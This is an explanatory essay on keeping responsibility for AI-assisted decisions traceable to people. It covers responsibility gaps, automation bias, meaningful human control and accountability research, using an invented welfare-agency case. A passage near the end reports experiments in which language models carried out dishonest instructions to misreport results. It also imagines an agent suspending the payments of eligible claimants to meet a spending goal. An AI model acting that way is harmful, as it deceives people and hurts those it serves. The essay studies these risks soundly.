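# Designing AI assistance so that responsibility for decisions stays traceable to people

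## What does it mean for a decision to stay traceable to a person?

A decision is traceable to a person if it is possible to establish afterwards who decided what, what information they had, and what power they had to decide otherwise. This can be difficult when the person uses a decision support system, which is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. Welfare offices, hospitals, banks and armed forces use such systems, and many of the newer ones run on artificial intelligence (AI). A person's name stays on each decision, but much of the work behind it, from gathering the facts to proposing an answer, moves to the software and to the people who built, bought and configured it. If the decision turns out badly, it can be hard to tell who made it and who should answer for it.

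In an invented case, a public benefits agency buys a decision support system that reviews disability payments. The system recommends suspending a woman's payment because, according to its records, she never returned her medical review form. She had returned it, but a clerk had scanned it and filed it under the wrong label. Anyone who opened her full file would find it there. A benefits officer reads the recommendation and clicks "accept" after six seconds. Without the payment, the woman cannot afford her medication, and she ends up in hospital. The officer later says that the system decided, the agency says that the officer did because the officer's name is on the suspension, and the vendor says that its software only advised.

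Some public agencies already work in roughly this way. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses food-aid cases and flags possible problems. States have money at stake because most of those with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to cover part of the benefits themselves, and the national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025. The harm is also realistic. In *'I just wanted to give up'*, Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) describe Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan. Because of an error in its benefits system, the state denied her Medicaid, the public health insurance she qualified for, and it reversed the mistake only after she had pushed back for months. The reporters attribute such denials to IT errors, so the cases are evidence of the harm and of how slowly it is corrected,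 but they are little evidence about AI advice.

### What "responsible" can mean

The officer, the agency and the vendor disagree partly because the word "responsible" covers several different relations. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story that Johnson reproduces in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. A ship's captain has responsibility for his passengers because of his post. He drinks, the ship sinks, and he is responsible in the sense that he caused the loss. Courts then hold him responsible, meaning liable. The captain maintains that the winter storms were responsible, which may be true as a statement about causes.

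Causing an outcome is the least demanding of these relations. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count someone or something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By that test, the causes in the benefits case include the clerk's wrong label, the system's output, the officer's click, and the manager's choice to let one click stop a payment. So the officer is right that the system helped cause the harm, but this does little to establish who is responsible, because a storm can also be a cause in this sense.

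Holding the deciding role means having particular tasks and duties. The officer's task is to decide, the agency has a legal duty to pay people who qualify, and the vendor has to supply software that performs as agreed. Porter and colleagues add that, for an organisation to assign a role appropriately, the duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. An agency that orders its officers to check every recommendation thoroughly and also to clear two hundred a day has probably given them a role nobody could perform.

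*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than everyday use does, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, publishing information is not enough if nobody in particular can question it. The officer is accountable to a supervisor, the agency to courts, auditors and the legislature, and the vendor to the agency that holds its contract. Nobody can call today's benefits software to account in this way, although *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) sets out a research programme for software agents that could give accounts of their conduct and demand them from others.

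Moral blame requires more than a duty to explain. For Porter and colleagues, a person deserves blame only if they were a cause of the harm, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Someone can therefore be accountable for a decision, explain it fully, and still be blameless. Whether the officer deserves blame depends on facts about the workplace that the case has not yet given. The managers may deserve some blame too, particularly if they knew that officers were accepting recommendations within seconds and changed nothing.

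Liability is a legal duty to bear a penalty or pay for the harm, and it does not always fall on whoever is to blame. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm of a kind the duty covers. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong, so the agency might have to pay for the officer's carelessness. The vendor might face a product liability claim, or a contract claim from the agency. Porter and colleagues leave public law out of their scheme, though a claimant would often use it to challenge the suspension itself. There is therefore no general answer to who is liable in the benefits case, and a court could find against the agency without finding that any individual behaved badly.

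### Three questions

Engineers and standards bodies have their own definitions of traceability. The US standards institute NIST, as Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes it, wants security-relevant actions to lead back to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets a higher bar: records of what a system did should connect to people's understanding of its operation and to the decision processes underlying it. For a decision that software recommended and a person took, the requirement comes down to three questions:

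- Who decided?
- What did that person know and see?
- Could that person have decided otherwise?

The questions about knowledge and alternatives correspond to two of the conditions for moral blame. An investigator who cannot answer them has no fair basis for either blaming or clearing the officer.

Suppose the agency's log contains one line about the suspension, with the officer's staff number, the claimant's case number, the word "accept" and the time. Two different offices could have produced that line. In the first, the officer has twenty minutes for each case, the screen lists every document in the file, and one click rejects a recommendation. In the second, the officer has two hundred cases a day, the screen shows only the recommendation, and opening the full file takes five minutes. Each rejection there also needs a supervisor's signature and lowers the officer's performance score. The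 log line is identical in both offices because it identifies who decided but doesn't record whether that person had a realistic chance to check the recommendation or reject it.

Azarang reaches a similar view of approvals in software releases. On his scale of pre-release checks, he ranks an authorised person's approval that requires no evidence just above no check at all. He also sets a stricter condition, which compares what the person authorised, and when, with the evidence behind it. He concedes that even this cannot distinguish real consideration from a ritual.

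Reconstructing what the officer knew and saw is harder than it sounds. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imagined hospital system in which software drafts visit notes and follow-up plans that clinicians can accept, edit or overwrite. Months later, a safety team notices that patients with abnormal test results got their follow-up late. The team needs to know which version of the software was running, with which settings, and how often clinicians accepted a draft almost unchanged. According to the paper, such details are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and email threads in many real deployments. The agency would similarly need to know which version its officer used, what the screen showed at that moment, what the file contained, and whether the officer opened it. Even complete records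 would show only what the officer had the chance to see, so the agency would still have to infer what the officer took in.

A "reject" button by itself is little proof that a person could have decided otherwise. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone while an AI system left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions. People with one action available felt less responsible for a crash, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also refuse every action, but they seldom did, probably because refusing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice and argue that it cannot support moral responsibility. Their experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. Still, the idea fits the overloaded office rather well, because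 the agency punishes people there for using the button.

The answer can also make it unclear who decided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a prediction (this claimant probably no longer qualifies), a recommendation (suspend), a decision (accept) and an execution (the payment stops). It assesses the decision by whether the person exercised "a judgement or a reflex" and whether they could in fact have overridden the recommendation. In the *SCHUFA* case, about credit scoring, it reads the law as treating the score itself as the decision, because the lender simply adopted it. The book draws from this the ethical principle that whoever answers for an unexamined recommendation also answers for the decision. On that principle, the agency's argument from the name on the suspension looks weak, at least in the overloaded office, where the agency itself arranged the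 work so that nobody would examine the recommendations.

A design for AI assistance can do three separate things: name a person, make that person actually judge the case, and leave evidence of what the person knew. A compulsory signature names a person but may do nothing else. An officer who has to study the file before seeing the recommendation may judge carefully but leave no record of it. A stored copy of the screen is good evidence of what the software displayed, but it doesn't show whether the officer read it.

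### Following the machine, and blaming the wrong party

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, instead of checking other available evidence. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes people disregarding contradictory information, or not looking for it, once a computer has offered a solution. Experimenters have observed the resulting errors in simulated flight. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it. The officer makes one by accepting the suspension when the returned form is in the file. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The officer would make one by passing over a claimant whose file contains a doctor's letter supporting a higher payment, because the system raised no alert.

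However, a six-second click does not prove automation bias. The definition requires that other evidence was available, and in the overloaded office an officer could consult it only by falling behind on the day's cases. A reviewer who sees only the speed of the click may blame the officer's carelessness when the fault lies mostly in the workload and the screen.

The problem changes somewhat with an AI agent, which carries out actions itself, sometimes after asking a person for approval. An agent in the benefits agency might find the case, draft the letter to the claimant and stop the payment, with the officer approving one step or none. The three questions still apply, but now to the people who set the agent's permissions as well as anyone who approved its actions.

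Blame can be misplaced in two opposite ways. One is to shift it onto the model, as the officer does. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed the computer as scapegoat among four barriers to accountability, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) updates her list for machine learning. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal part but intends nothing. Another of her barriers, ownership without liability, fits the vendor, which owns and sells the product but disclaims what follows from its use. A third is the problem of many hands, in which the number of people involved makes it easier for each to blame someone else. If all these excuses succeed, it may appear that nobody is responsible for the harm, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

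An organisation can also blame a person who had little power. Porter and colleagues describe clinicians who serve as the last safeguard after a long chain of design and purchasing decisions, and who risk bearing all the liability when they follow a faulty recommendation. A person in that position is a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they could hardly control. The agency's defence puts the officer of the overloaded office in the same position.

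Guarding against one of these failures can make the other worse. If the agency reacts to the scandal by requiring officers to sign every suspension, they will find it harder to say that the system decided, but the agency will find it easier to blame them. If the caseload stays at two hundred a day, the officers will have no more power to decide well than they had before.

Designers can combine four main tools to keep a decision traceable to a person. A recorded justification is a set of reasons that the human decision maker writes down and signs before the decision takes effect. Friction is any deliberate obstacle to quickly accepting the system's answer, such as requiring the decision maker to enter their own answer before seeing it. An approval step holds back an action, often one that an AI agent proposes, until a person with authority permits it. An audit trail is a time-ordered record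 that lets someone who was not there reconstruct the decision.

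## When is it fair to hold a person responsible for a decision an AI recommended?

An agency could use all four of these tools and still blame the wrong person, so its designers need to know what makes blame fair. Philosophers have mostly approached this question by asking whether AI can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument runs roughly as follows, with a third premise that *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) spells out:

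1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened, including a choice between alternatives.
2. Nobody who builds or operates a machine that keeps learning in use can fully predict or control what it will do.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

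The first premise matches how people treat simpler machines. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, because they knew how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. To support the second premise, Matthias imagines a lift system that learns from passenger traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had been changing its own settings since installation. It also learned by trial and error, which makes some errors unavoidable.

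Matthias rejects the solution of having a human expert check every output of a cancer-diagnosis system intended for places without specialists, and adds that nobody would need such machines if each could come with an expert. The benefits agency is a counterexample, since it uses the software and also employs the officer. But Matthias also observes that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast to follow. The officer in the overloaded office is in much the same position, though because of the screen and the caseload.

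The benefits system might not learn at all, and it made a simple mistake about a label. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that such systems can also produce responsibility gaps, as large bureaucracies did before AI, and they distinguish four kinds. A culpability gap, the kind Matthias described, arises when everyone involved in a harm has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to others, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain a decision to a court or legislature, often because programmers and data analysts at private contractors now make the real choices. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when the people who design, buy or use a system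 do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If a law made the agency compensate the woman automatically, she might still get no explanation, and managers would have little reason to look for the next mislabelled form.

### Do gaps exist, and are they bad?

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that somebody chose to install the AI and is responsible for that choice, just as a drunk driver who may have no control of the car at the moment of the crash is responsible for having chosen to drink. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) replies that if this argument always worked, it would be puzzling that so many people believe in gaps. This reply is weak, since all those people could be wrong.

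Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility can be traced back to an earlier choice only if that choice was itself at fault. A developer might build the least biased hiring system possible, and an employer might reasonably trust its accreditation, yet the system could still treat one unusual applicant unfairly in a way that nobody could foresee. Whether to call this a blameless harm or a responsibility gap is largely a question of wording. The remaining question is whether society should accept such harms.

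The philosophers Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that society should sometimes accept that no one is responsible for a harm caused by AI. Society already tolerates occasional bridge collapses when everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would tolerate AI failures on similar terms, provided that the risk is as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in responsibility are acceptable. But they object that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that this test risks leaving engineers to decide when engineers are to blame.

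Munch and colleagues go further and argue that a responsibility gap can have some value. They imagine a government choosing between human officials and an AI system to decide who qualifies for financial aid, where both would make the same number and kinds of errors. Either way, some people wrongly go without money, but using human officials is worse in one respect, because somebody has then done wrong. That official may face punishment and guilt, and they think the official's life goes worse even if nobody ever finds out. They base this last claim on the intuition that a parent whose daughter was hurt in a fight would hope she had not started it, even if the truth could never come out.

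They claim only that this is one reason to welcome gaps, and that other reasons may outweigh it. Baum and colleagues give two reasons against gaps. People who can expect blame have an incentive to decide carefully, and a victim of discrimination should be able to demand an apology and amends from someone. If the incentive works, the human officials would also make fewer errors than the thought experiment assumes. In any case, the benefits agency cannot use the argument in its defence, because it kept an officer in place to take the blame.

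### Control by someone in the chain

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define the kind of control that would prevent a responsibility gap. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons that select their own targets. Having a person present is not enough, since that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on. The two philosophers propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

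Tracking requires the people and software together to respond to the morally relevant facts and reasons, so that their behaviour would change if those did. One image classifier labelled photographs of wolves and huskies correctly but failed this test. It was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The benefits system similarly detected whether a correctly labelled form existed, rather than whether the woman had returned a form. An officer with twenty minutes per case could have made up for this, so that office as a whole might still meet the condition, but the overloaded office almost certainly does not.

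Tracing requires that an outcome can be linked to at least one suitable person in the chain of design and use. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, this person must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role.

Suppose nobody told the benefits officer that the system relies on labels and never reads the documents themselves. The officer then lacks the knowledge that tracing requires. If a training course had explained this, the officer would know that the files need checking, but checking two hundred files a day at five minutes each would take more than sixteen hours. In both cases, an investigator has to look further up the chain. The manager who set the caseload is a good candidate for responsibility if they knew about the weakness and could have lowered the quota.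 If the vendor concealed the weakness, the vendor may be responsible. If nobody in the chain had both the knowledge and the capacity, the agency was running a system outside meaningful human control, and the investigator still has to find out who allowed that.

The officer may also have had an earlier duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do his job, even though he also has to trust engineers and inspectors. By analogy, an officer who realised in the first week that nobody could check the files properly but kept quiet might share some responsibility, though only a little if speaking up would have achieved nothing.

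An organisation can easily meet the tracing condition nominally by appointing someone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the likely result. The person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Elish's concept is a strong objection to naming a person without giving that person control. Baum and colleagues see an advantage in having a human decision maker, because that person is an "easily detectable and plausible candidate" for responsibility. But a person can be easy to find only because they were closest to the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest this when they criticise the narrow idea of control that the legal process applied to the operator in a fatal Uber crash.

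### The system's reasons

Baum and colleagues argue that having a named person make the final decision closes the responsibility gap only if that person has access to the reasons for the recommendation. This follows from what philosophers call the epistemic condition, under which people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the descriptions that matter. For example, someone who switches on a light and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour knows that they are switching on a light, but is not in a position to know that they are harming anyone.

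The main example in the paper is Herbert, a personnel manager who uses an accredited hiring system. He reads the applications himself and puts April, a Black woman, among the best three for her work experience, Yale grades and languages. The system ranks her in the top ten but not in the top three, and gives no explanation. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that applicants with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Because Herbert cannot tell which, his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps or drops her. If he drops her and the system was biased, he has discriminated against her without being in a position to know it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination.

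They argue that a recommendation is pointless when the person and the system agree. When the two disagree and the person's own reasons are not decisive, an unexplained recommendation undermines the responsibility the person was there to bear. The first claim seems overstated, since a second opinion that agrees can reasonably raise someone's confidence. The second is more persuasive, and they propose that the system supply the main considerations that actually led to its output. If Herbert learned that it had given weight to April's university, hobbies and postcode, he could suspect that these stood in for race. In *That wasn't me!*, Schmidt, one of the paper's authors, adds that recruiters who still follow the recommendation after such an explanation understand its moral significance, so it is fair to hold them accountable.

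Herbert could sometimes settle the disagreement by checking whether he or the system has been right more often. Baum and colleagues accept this, but point out that the two records may be equally good, and that it is hard to know whether past hires were the best candidates. They also make exceptions for decisions that are too urgent for an explanation or too trivial to need one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that explanations are strictly necessary for responsibility. A military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the civilians it kills, even if nobody can explain what the weapon did. This seems right, but it applies only to people who knew they were taking such a risk. Herbert trusted an accredited product, and most officers do not choose their software.

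Explanations may also fail to prevent the mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites experiments in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them accept more. An explanation can therefore make it fairer to blame someone for an error without making the error less likely. In the benefits case, an explanation would probably have helped, because an officer with enough time can check the claim "no medical review form on record".

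### Whose values does the decision express?

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, raises a worry that applies even if the system gets all its facts right. Susan is a recruiter who values diversity, team spirit and a good work ethic, but is wary of workaholics. These judgements make a hiring decision hers. She starts using software that ranks candidates, but she cannot fully see how it weighs experience against other qualities. If she follows the ranking, the decision partly expresses value judgements she has never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. The gap is separate from blame, since Susan could deserve blame for relying on the ranking carelessly even though the values behind it were not hers.

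Zeiser considers three remedies. Developers could make the system's values visible, so that users can endorse or reject them. They could let users adjust those values. Or they could limit the software to providing information and let users decide what to do. This last remedy helps less than it seems to, because developers still have to decide what to measure, which data to collect and what standard of fairness to apply.

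In the benefits agency, the hidden value judgement might be how much evidence is enough to stop someone's payment. Adjustable values suit Susan better than the officer, because two claimants with the same facts should get the same answer whichever officer handles their case. The legislature and the agency should set the threshold for evidence. If the vendor set it by default instead, the suspension rests on the judgement of someone who had no authority to make it, and the officer's signature hides this.

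### Failing to look, and deferring

An officer may have enough time and a full file on the screen but still accept the wrongful suspension. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. An officer who never looks at contrary evidence within easy reach shows weak automation bias, which they treat as negligence. An officer who sees the evidence and follows the system anyway shows strong automation bias. They describe this as deference, which means treating the system's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from the system.

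Both labels apply only when the contrary evidence was accessible, which Jovchevski and colleagues take to mean that someone with the expertise for the role could have recognised it with proper effort. Neither label fits the overloaded office well, because the workload and the screen make it impractical to consult the file.

The deferring officer finds the returned form, assumes the system is right, and clicks "accept". If asked to justify the decision, the officer could only say that the system is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues consider that insufficient when somebody's fundamental interests are at stake. The agency keeps a person in the process to weigh the reasons in each case, and the system's general reliability is no substitute for weighing the evidence. They suggest that, in life-and-death decisions, an error made through such deference is more troubling than the same error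 by a fully automated system.

However, deference can also be sensible, for instance when a system is clearly more accurate than people and they have no practical way to check it. Sensible deference can be hard to tell from blameworthy deference, as in an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues that Jovchevski and colleagues use to illustrate strong automation bias. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples. They made 560 estimates with AI assistance, and in 67 of these they gave up their own assessment for the AI's. The change improved the estimate 29 times and spoiled a correct one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias. But the experts could not be sure at the time which changes would turn out badly, so the outcome is a poor guide to whether they deserve blame. Like Herbert, they may have had reasons that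 were not conclusive. The deferring officer is much easier to blame, because the returned form was conclusive evidence that the woman had returned it.

Employers can also cause people to defer to AI. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their professional risk. They also describe doctors who fear being marked as overprescribers if they depart from the advice of NarxCare, a system used in prescribing. The benefits agency creates similar pressure by lowering the performance score of officers who reject recommendations. An officer who defers for that reason is not biased, and much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the scoring. The philosophers recommend "reflection machines", which prompt users to think critically about a decision,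 but a prompt would not remove the pressure to defer.

### Time, information, competence and authority

An officer deserves blame for accepting a bad recommendation only if the design of the work gives them at least four things. An organisation can check for all of them before anything goes wrong.

- **Time:** The officer must be able to examine each case at the real caseload, including on busy days. A rule that says "check every file" does not create the hours to do it.
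- **Information:** The officer needs the evidence about the claimant, the main reasons for the recommendation, and a plain account of the system's known weaknesses.
- **Competence:** The officer must be able to recognise when the evidence contradicts the recommendation. Herbert, for example, would need to know that a postcode can stand in for race. If his employer never taught him this, Baum and colleagues suggest that the responsibility may lie with whoever should have prepared him for the role.
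- **Authority to refuse:** The officer must be able to reject a recommendation without a penalty, and the rejection must actually keep the payment going.

If one of these is missing, the officer has at least a partial excuse, and the investigator should ask who withheld it and whether that person could have done otherwise. An officer who has all four is not automatically to blame, because someone who reads the file carefully and makes a reasonable mistake has met the standard of care, even if the claimant is harmed.

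Providing all four for every case is expensive. An agency that cannot afford it might do better to automate the decision openly and take responsibility for the errors itself, which would at least keep its officers from being blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. But the law may not allow this. In the EU, for example, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Such a rule gives an agency a reason to keep an officer in the process, but the officer's presence alone does not make it fair to blame them.

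## Do people who use a decision aid feel less responsible, and does accountability help?

An officer may have the time, information, competence and authority to judge a case properly and still not judge it, because the software seems responsible for the decision. Designers add signatures, written reasons and approval steps partly to prevent this. They assume that decision aids make people feel less responsible, and that people decide more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. Researchers have tested both assumptions, at first mostly in simulated cockpits and more recently with people who use AI.

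### The moral buffer

Cummings argued in 2006 that an interface can become a moral buffer, which lets its user feel distant from the consequences of a decision. She was thinking mainly of weapons and medical systems. Part of the distance is physical, since the user may never see the people the decision affects. For evidence of this, she cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks (which were fake). By her account, 70 percent of the volunteers refused when they could see the other person, but only 35 percent did when they couldn't.

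People can also distance themselves from a decision by treating the computer as the one who made it. Cummings cites interviews with 29 male computer science students who, despite plenty of experience with computers, held them at least partly responsible for computer errors. She adds that a system can seem like an independent agent if it acts without human intervention and gives its operator little feedback.

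Cummings's main medical example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a scoring system that helps hospital doctors estimate when further treatment of a critically ill patient would be futile. Its designers recommended it only as one source of advice on whether to withdraw life support. But Cummings describes how, if the scores keep proving accurate, overworked staff may rely on them more and more, until following the score becomes the default. A doctor could then say that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. This would be a poor excuse. Doctors generally regard APACHE as good at predicting outcomes for groups of patients, not for individuals, so somebody still has to judge whether a particular patient is like the rest of the group.

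Cummings presents this as something that could happen and reports no case in which it did. Milgram's volunteers had no computer advising them, so his results support her point about distance better than her point about software. She also worries that a cheerful cartoon dog, the help feature in a military planning tool, might make planning an attack feel less serious. That is plausible, but she cites no test of it. In 2006 the moral buffer was a reasonable hypothesis with fairly little direct evidence.

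### Errors in a simulated cockpit

There was already better evidence about what people do when they have an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and the correct response. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

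The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with the aid missed 2.44. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

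The aided group still gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with about 84 for the unaided group. An employer could reasonably install such an aid, but its staff would then make errors they had hardly ever made before.

Questionnaire answers suggest that the students who used the aid made these errors because they felt less responsible for the monitoring tasks. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the tasks tended to miss more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to follow more wrong instructions (0.66). Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors well, because these students guessed on average that it had announced only 81 percent of the events, when it had announced 94 percent.

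This result falls short of proving the moral buffer. The data come from only 39 students, who answered after the flights and may have been explaining their own mistakes to themselves. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.59, so handing over responsibility is hard to separate from simply trusting the aid. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who hands over "responsibility for gauge events" may just mean that watching the gauges was now the aid's job, whoever they thought would deserve blame.

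Later research has confirmed the errors more firmly than this explanation for them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

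*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The radiologists are a clear exception. But an officer with two hundred cases a day has a similar incentive to hurry, so the results from online workers may also apply to overloaded offices.

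### Does working with AI reduce felt responsibility?

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to causing it, but they did not hold the developer any more responsible than the other groups did. Some of the responsibility they did not feel therefore seems to have gone to nobody, which is roughly how a person would experience a responsibility gap.

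In the rounds before the unavoidable crash, people restricted to a single option chose correctly more often than anyone else, because the AI had removed every wrong answer. A designer who cared only about safety might choose this version, even though the human overseer felt least responsible in it. Faas and colleagues accept that limiting people's choices can be legitimate, but they question whether the law should require a human overseer in a design where that person adds so little.

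Other experiments have found that working with AI can make people feel *more* responsible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine processing bank loans in a team of two. In the story, the team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants, without any indication of which member had caused it. The 302 participants in the first study rated their own responsibility at about 48 out of 100 with an AI teammate and about 41 with a human one. In two later studies, the difference was about ten points. People apparently saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and so took more responsibility themselves.

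This is good evidence against the idea that people always blame the machine when they can. But the participants were imagining a mistake, and had no job or reputation to protect. The AI was also compared with a human teammate, whereas the moral buffer concerns someone who would otherwise decide alone. People often put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Someone could well feel less responsible with an AI than alone, but more responsible than with a colleague who could share the blame. None of these experiments compared all three situations.

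Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, measured both how responsible people felt and what they decided. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and gave participants no feedback on their results.

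The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent tended to trust its competence more and to give it more of the responsibility for the outcome. Both were associated with abandoning more correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. But among people with similar levels of trust and felt responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent followed less wrong advice. The harmful effects were slightly larger than this benefit.

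This result is awkward for Baum and colleagues, who want systems to give reasons so that a person can properly take responsibility for the decision. An explanation may give people the knowledge they need for that while making them less inclined to use it. But the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers controlled only who saw explanations, and the later links in the chain are correlations. The direct correlation between seeing an explanation and giving the AI responsibility was only 0.10, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The questions also asked partly about credit, such as whether the AI "should get credit for most of what was accomplished", and someone could agree with that and still accept the blame for a bad decision.

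Still, as in Skitka's experiment more than twenty-five years earlier, people who left more of the responsibility to the system also accepted more of its mistakes. One plausibly causes the other, but neither experiment establishes this.

Delegation may also distance people from a dishonest act, because they can benefit from it without carrying it out or even describing it. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, participants could earn more if a machine misreported the results of die rolls. They asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a broad goal, or examples to learn from, than when they had to specify exactly what it should report. When other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, large language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out the fully dishonest ones. Explicitly prohibiting the particular kind of cheating reduced the models'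 compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

These experiments suggest a risk with AI agents, although they measured what people asked for and so do not establish that participants felt less responsible. A benefits manager who would never order staff to suspend payments to people who qualify might still tell an agent to cut spending by a tenth and not ask how. If the agent then suspended those payments, anyone investigating would need to see the manager's instruction as well as the agent's actions.

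### Does accountability reduce the errors?

If people check less when they feel less responsible, making them accountable might help. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were less prone to automation bias in a simulated cockpit. This could mean that accountability reduces the bias, or only that conscientious people both feel accountable and check their instruments.

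Skitka, Mosier and Burdick separated these possibilities in 2000 by telling some people in a flight simulation that they would be held accountable. As Cummings summarises the results, those who had to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. This is still some of the most direct evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias.

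In a 1998 simulator study of professional pilots, holding some of them accountable made no significant difference to their performance, possibly because professional pilots already expect to answer for their flying and an experimenter's demand adds little. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this second comparison only after seeing the main result, and, as in the 1996 study, conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully.

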